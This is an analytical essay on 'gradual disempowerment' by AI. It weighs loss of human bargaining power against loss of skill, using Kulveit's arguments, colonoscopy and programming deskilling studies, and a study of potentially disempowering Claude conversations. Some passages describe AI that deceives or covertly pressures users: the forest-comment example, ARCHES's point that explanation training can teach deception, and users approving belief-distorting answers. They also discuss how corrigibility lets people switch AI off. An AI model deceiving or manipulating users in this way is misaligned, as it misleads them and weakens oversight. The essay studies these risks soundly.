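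Pensioners, children and disabled people do have allies with leverage. Workers who expect to draw a pension later have a reason to protect pensioners. Children have parents who work and vote, and most children will one day do both. Disabled people have relatives, and anyone might become disabled. We could learn how much the protection depends on these allies by looking at what happens when a government turns against one of these groups.

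Nazi officials called disabled people a burden, and between January 1940 and August 1941 they murdered more than 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes in gas chambers. Relatives and clergymen protested, and Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings when he needed public support for the war. Staff later resumed killing patients less conspicuously, by starvation and drugs. The patients had no leverage, but their families and churches had a little, which seems to have won them a partial and temporary reprieve. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed.

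Farm animals have fewer powerful advocates. People slaughter around 80 billion land animals a year, many after short lives in crowded sheds. The meat industry depends on chickens, but this has not helped them, because they cannot withhold what the industry takes from them.

Horses are a closer parallel to workers whom machines replace. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Owners bred fewer and sent many to slaughter because they cost money to feed, not out of hostility. Many horses today, like most cats and dogs, have comfortable lives because someone is fond of them, but their owners decide where they live and whether they breed.

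These cases suggest that powerless people do well when somebody with power cares about them. The argument from leverage tends to leave out the caring. People have campaigned for strangers, and even for chickens, with nothing to gain. But they needed votes, money or a hearing to achieve anything, and people could lose all of these if human work were no longer needed. There is also no precedent for a whole population becoming dependent at once. Children are safe partly because there are adults to protect them. If everyone became as dependent as a child, the only protectors left would be the few people who owned the machines, or the machines themselves.

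### AI that speaks for people

Some researchers hope that AI can fill that role. Each person might have a delegate, an AI system that reads proposed laws, votes her shares, checks what government ministries and her bank are doing, and bargains for her. Even the poorest citizen could have something like a team of lawyers and accountants. This would be a good answer to Christiano's worry that people can no longer follow what institutions do.

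It addresses the loss of leverage less completely. A brilliant negotiator can do little for a client who has nothing the other side wants. The client would depend on her legal rights and on somebody being willing to enforce them.

Kulveit also has doubts about who would build these delegates. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) describes alignment researchers who tell him that aligned AI will either solve the problem later or never exist, in which case everyone is doomed anyway. He grants that better thinking might solve the problem, but he does not expect a superhuman AI to be one person's faithful representative, running privately at home. A powerful company or government will probably have made that AI, and by then weaker AI will already have reduced the institution's need for people. If each individual had a loyal AI, individuals must somehow have already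 gained much of the power that companies and states hold now.

Suppose a woman rents an AI delegate from a large AI company and asks it to organize support for a tax on large AI companies. The delegate may do so loyally, but the company wrote the rules it follows, can change them overnight, and has an obvious interest in the result. A law could require delegates to put their users first, as many countries require lawyers to do for their clients, but legislators would still have to be willing to pass it.

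Kulveit's title refers to the shell game, in which a swindler moves a pea between shells. When he says that people will lose economic power, others reply that the state will redistribute income. When he doubts the state, they say that democratic culture will keep it honest, and when he doubts culture, they return to economics or government. Each reply is reasonable, but each relies on another part of society to solve the problem, and someone has to say where it will be solved. Appealing to AI delegates can avoid the question in the same way, if the reply to every difficulty is that a sufficiently clever AI will deal with it.

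Kulveit uses "flinch" to mean that capable listeners change the subject, for instance to whether machines will ever be better at giving massages. He suspects that careers and funding are part of the reason. His example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which is specific about curing diseases but, on the economy, mainly says that society will need a broader conversation. Kulveit presents all this as a personal impression and ends by admitting that he doesn't know what is going on. These reactions would be a poor argument for his conclusion in any case, because listeners also change the subject when they find an argument weak.

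The researchers who replied were divided. One, who works on technical alignment, did not know how to refute the worry and admitted to an impulse to dismiss it because the technical work offered a clearer way forward. That researcher planned to continue the technical work but thought that some others should consider switching. A more sceptical commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* believed, though only weakly, that people are usually short-sighted but sometimes consider the consequences and act against their immediate incentives.

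A similar disagreement appears in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. One participant claims that current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient, and that nobody would know what to do even if they fully succeeded. Another disagrees, pointing to corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility would make mistakes much easier to reverse, but it doesn't determine whose corrections the system accepts. If only its owner can correct it, everyone else still has to persuade the owner. Mowshowitz thinks all the known options look horrible.

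The sceptics' case is strongest if people act early. While companies still needed customers and governments still needed taxpayers, even delegates that only helped their users notice a bad law, find one another and organize a boycott would be valuable. People could use that time to secure shares in AI companies, a legal right to a loyal delegate, and courts that could enforce both.

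## What a focus on bargaining power misses about skill

An AI delegate that warns of a bad law is useful only to a client who can judge whether the warning is right. Shares and votes, too, are useful only to owners who know what to do with them. The 2025 paper says little about such abilities because its argument holds even if everyone stays as capable as they are now. But losing skills can make people lose bargaining power, and it can harm them even if they keep that power.

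### How skill supports leverage

Writing on gradual disempowerment is mostly about how much institutions need people, but in Emerson's theory, how much people need institutions also matters. Skill makes people less dependent on machines and the companies that supply them, because people who can do the work themselves have an alternative.

Suppose a hospital rents an AI system to read its scans, and the readings are worth 100 a day. The hospital's own doctors could do the same work for 60, leaving the hospital 40 better off than if it had no readings, so the AI company can charge at most 60. If the doctors fall out of practice and their readings are worth only 70, going back to them would leave the hospital 10 better off, and the company can charge up to 90. Once nobody at the hospital can read a scan, the company can charge the full 100, and the hospital can no longer credibly threaten to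 cancel the contract.

This protection shrinks as machines improve. If better AI made the readings worth 1,000, doctors as skilled as before would lower the highest possible fee only to 960. A human fallback is worth much more where people need the service to survive. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* warns that switching off a faulty AI system may be politically impossible if society relies on it for something like food distribution. A country that could still distribute food without AI, even slowly and expensively, could switch the system off.

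People also need judgement to use the rights they have. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might tell her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs ahead of the environment. Or, short of time, she might ask it to write her public comment, which then fails to express her view. In each case she still has the right to comment, but she ends up using it against her own wishes.

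Supervising a delegate takes skill too. ARCHES compares delegating to AI with a chief executive, Alice, handing work to an employee, Bob. Alice has to understand roughly how Bob works, explain what she wants and be able to stop him, for instance by cancelling his building access. If she no longer understands the work, she may still have the right to dismiss him but not know when to use it. She could ask for explanations, but ARCHES points out that training AI to give convincing explanations amounts to training it to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake.

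Checking work is often easier than doing it, so people could lose much of their skill and still be competent supervisors. Alice could also hire a second AI system to look for faults in the first one's work, and would then only have to judge between them. People can safely lose skill as long as they keep enough to spot a serious error.

### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors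 found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments for Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that extra work could have affected the doctors' performance, since the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

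A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than a confirmed adenoma.

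| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once AI was taken away, neither group's results differed significantly from baseline. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often at the end than at the beginning, five found them more often, and two found them about as often.

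The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while they treated others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off after AI is removed. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on a system that didn't help them. The trial could have missed a modest change among the less experienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

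AI may even help doctors learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later scored better on quality measures, though the study reviewed past records of only six doctors.

If deskilling is real but temporary, a hospital could still threaten to give up its AI. But its doctors would miss more growths for a while, and the AI company would know this in negotiations.

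### Skills that people never learn

The Polish doctors had learned to work without AI before they started using it, but people who use AI while learning may never gain that ability. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a software library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

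The researchers say the group with AI scored 17 percent lower, although the gap they report, 4.15 points out of 27, is closer to 15 percent. That group was not significantly faster at the tasks either. The scores differed most on questions about debugging, or finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill a person would need to supervise an AI programmer. The programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing its errors.

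How people used the assistant seems to have made a large difference to their quiz scores. Four programmers who left all the coding to AI finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent. Two who had AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more curious to begin with.

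The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. It used GPT-4o, a chatbot from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with newer systems that write code with little human involvement. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as "mostly junior" in a summary, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Programmers with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, so the problem may affect anyone learning something new.

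In early trials of the experiment, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, some after explicit warnings. They had little reason to care about learning Trio, but their behaviour suggests that schools and employers could find it hard to make people practise without AI.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that successive groups of learners practise differently in a way that is consistent with AI use, but its tests do not establish that AI caused the difference. Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost a chance to learn while doing the work, unlike people who stop training because they expect machines to take over.

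### Dependence on a company that needs its customers

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also wrote *Who's in Charge?* with Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic. The 2025 paper is about institutions, but *Who's in Charge?* measures what happens to individuals when they talk to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It calls people situationally disempowered if they hold false beliefs about their circumstances, or if their judgements or actions don't fit their own values. This definition doesn't include wealth or freedom, so even a prisoner could count as empowered.

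The researchers had Claude models rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The models looked for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, or that the user was handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, about one in 1,300. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

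Some users asked Claude what to say at every step of a romance and sent its words unchanged. A few later wrote that they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others asked whether to shower or eat first. Signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of an action the user regretted appeared in 0.018 percent. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

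The study covers one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it can't show how a person changes over months. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 percent of them were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be that close in every case except the severe ones.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. Claude may have changed, different people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems.

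Users gave these potentially harmful conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell well below average when users had come to regret an action, but stayed high when they had adopted a false belief. This complicates the idea that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Anthropic needs satisfied customers, and some customers seem satisfied with conversations that may harm them. In a separate test on 360 prompts designed to invite potentially harmful answers, a model that Anthropic trained to predict which answers people prefer neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

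Someone who asks a chatbot whether to eat before showering may also have a job, pay taxes and vote. Her employer and government need her as much as ever, so no measure of her bargaining power would show a problem.

Sharma and colleagues expect something similar at work. Before people compete with AI working alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If the people on those teams let AI decide what matters, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values while humans still have the jobs. People would then lose influence before companies can do without them, though the conversations don't test this prediction.

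### The value of being able to do things

Sharma and colleagues don't treat every lost skill as a loss of power. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still understand her situation and act on her values. Her bargaining position is no worse either, as long as the GPS works.

Many people would still think she had lost something. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people enjoy using abilities they have developed, and enjoy it more as they become more complex. If he was right, a comfortable life in which machines did everything difficult would lack an important pleasure, even if people kept all their votes and property. Several participants who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study said they wished they had paid more attention to Trio, and described feeling lazy or having gaps in their understanding.

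People can keep a skill that nobody needs. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, but millions of people still study the game. Few people, though, would learn to audit a bank or run a water system for pleasure, and a society without such skills would find it hard to check its machines or switch them off. So hobbies might preserve much of the enjoyment of being skilled but little of the bargaining power that comes from it.

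People who prioritize bargaining power could reply that those who have it can decide for themselves which skills are worth keeping. This reply works best for people who have had a skill and know what they would be giving up. Children who learn everything with AI might never be able to compare having a skill with lacking it.

### What each view would measure

Critch and Krueger would look for enfeeblement by testing people, while Kulveit and his co-authors would look for disempowerment in the economy, companies and the law.

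| | Enfeeblement | Loss of leverage |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Attention, literacy and memory | AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the complexity of law |
| Where to look | People working without AI | National accounts, company records and legislation |
| What this could miss | Capable people whom nobody needs | People with jobs and votes who let AI do their thinking |
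| What to protect | Education and practice | Work, ownership and political rights |

Some of these measures would be hard to interpret. When a doctor and an AI system read a scan together, national accounts don't record how much of the value came from each. The complexity of law matters only relative to citizens' ability to understand it. They could lose track of the law because it had grown more complicated or because they had become worse at reading it. Asking a sample of people to explain what a new law requires of them would detect the loss of understanding in either case.

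Researchers have built few of these measures for whole societies. The 2025 paper proposed, among other things, tracking how much widely consumed content AI creates, and Visokay and colleagues' count of AI text on the web comes close to that. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone.

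Measures for individuals are further along. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that others can apply them to other companies' chatbots. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index that compares what a person could have achieved alone with what she can expect to achieve while taking an AI's advice. If she could have gained 100 alone and can now expect 80, the index is 20. The index is purely theoretical so far, and the paper leaves advisers who change what she wants to future work.

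*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and combines individuals' power into a total that an AI system could try to increase. It does not investigate how people affect one another's power, so it leaves out much of what a union or a voting bloc does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sketches a 0-to-1 scale of human influence but leaves open how that influence is divided among people, so a high score could describe a society in which a few people decided everything.

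A more practical test would be to turn off an organization's AI for a day and see what still worked, much like the regular checks that Moon and Boudreaux recommend. A bad result would show that the organization depended on AI and that its staff could not replace it. The test would not show whether the organization still needed its staff while the AI was running.

### Schooling and reserved jobs

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) suggests teaching people to resist the patterns that Sharma and colleagues found, and matches the goals of an AI literacy course to those patterns. The match is strongest for false beliefs and for handing over judgements and actions, and weaker for emotional attachment and reliance. The author made the comparison after reading the Claude study and warns that hindsight may have influenced it. The author also knows of no direct evidence that learning how AI works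 makes people less likely to treat it as human.

Even a perfect course would not make its graduates needed. They might recognize every flattering answer and still have nothing to offer an employer that has automated its work. If governments no longer needed educated workers, people might even have to use their votes to keep the schools open.

Reserving jobs for people has the opposite weakness. Suppose a law requires a doctor to approve every scan that AI reads, and she approves one every two minutes. She and her colleagues have leverage, because the hospital can't use the readings without their signatures. But if they can no longer read scans themselves, their approval causes delay without making patients safer. The hospital could then make a good case for repealing the law, and patients would have little reason to defend it unless doctors could show that they regularly caught mistakes.

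An expert commenting on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre worried that human overseers might put less effort into their own decisions once AI was introduced. Hospitals could try to prevent this by having doctors do some of the work unaided, but the Polish doctors still performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused their results to fall, that much unaided practice did not prevent it.

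Asking doctors to record their own reading before seeing the AI's might work better. It would make them think about every scan and leave a record of how often they caught something the AI missed. It would also take longer, so hospitals competing on cost would be tempted to drop it unless the law required it of all of them. Patients and doctors would need enough political influence to get such a law passed and keep it in force.

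### One name for two worries

In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* used "gradual disempowerment" to cover both lost skills and lost bargaining power. In its scenario, AI takes over human work and decisions and "degrades human cognition along the way". The article credits the term to the 2025 paper but opens with a warning that people may become thoughtless "approvers" of what machines do.

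Its main example is an imaginary firm called Hammer Co. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, so Hammer Co. has to fire its workers and do the same. The question of how long it will take people to forget the finer points of making hammers comes up only afterwards. The workers lose their jobs while they are still good at them, and better training would not have prevented this.

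Margaret Mitchell, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, warned in a CBS News interview that people who stop practising a skill will lose it and that nobody will then be able to fix AI systems when they fail. Kulveit, whom CBS News also interviewed, warned that states are less likely to be democratic if they no longer need their citizens. These dangers are connected, because a society that can't repair or replace its AI is in a poor position to bargain with whoever controls it.

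Combining lost skill and lost bargaining power makes it harder to see what each remedy can do. Mitchell recommends "strategic friction", or set points where people must stay involved and pay attention. This could help an overseer stay competent, but it would not have saved the workers at Hammer Co. A rival without such points could make hammers more cheaply, and most customers in the story just want the cheapest ones. Kulveit thinks people who have to compete with machines will probably lose, so he sees the task as avoiding that competition.
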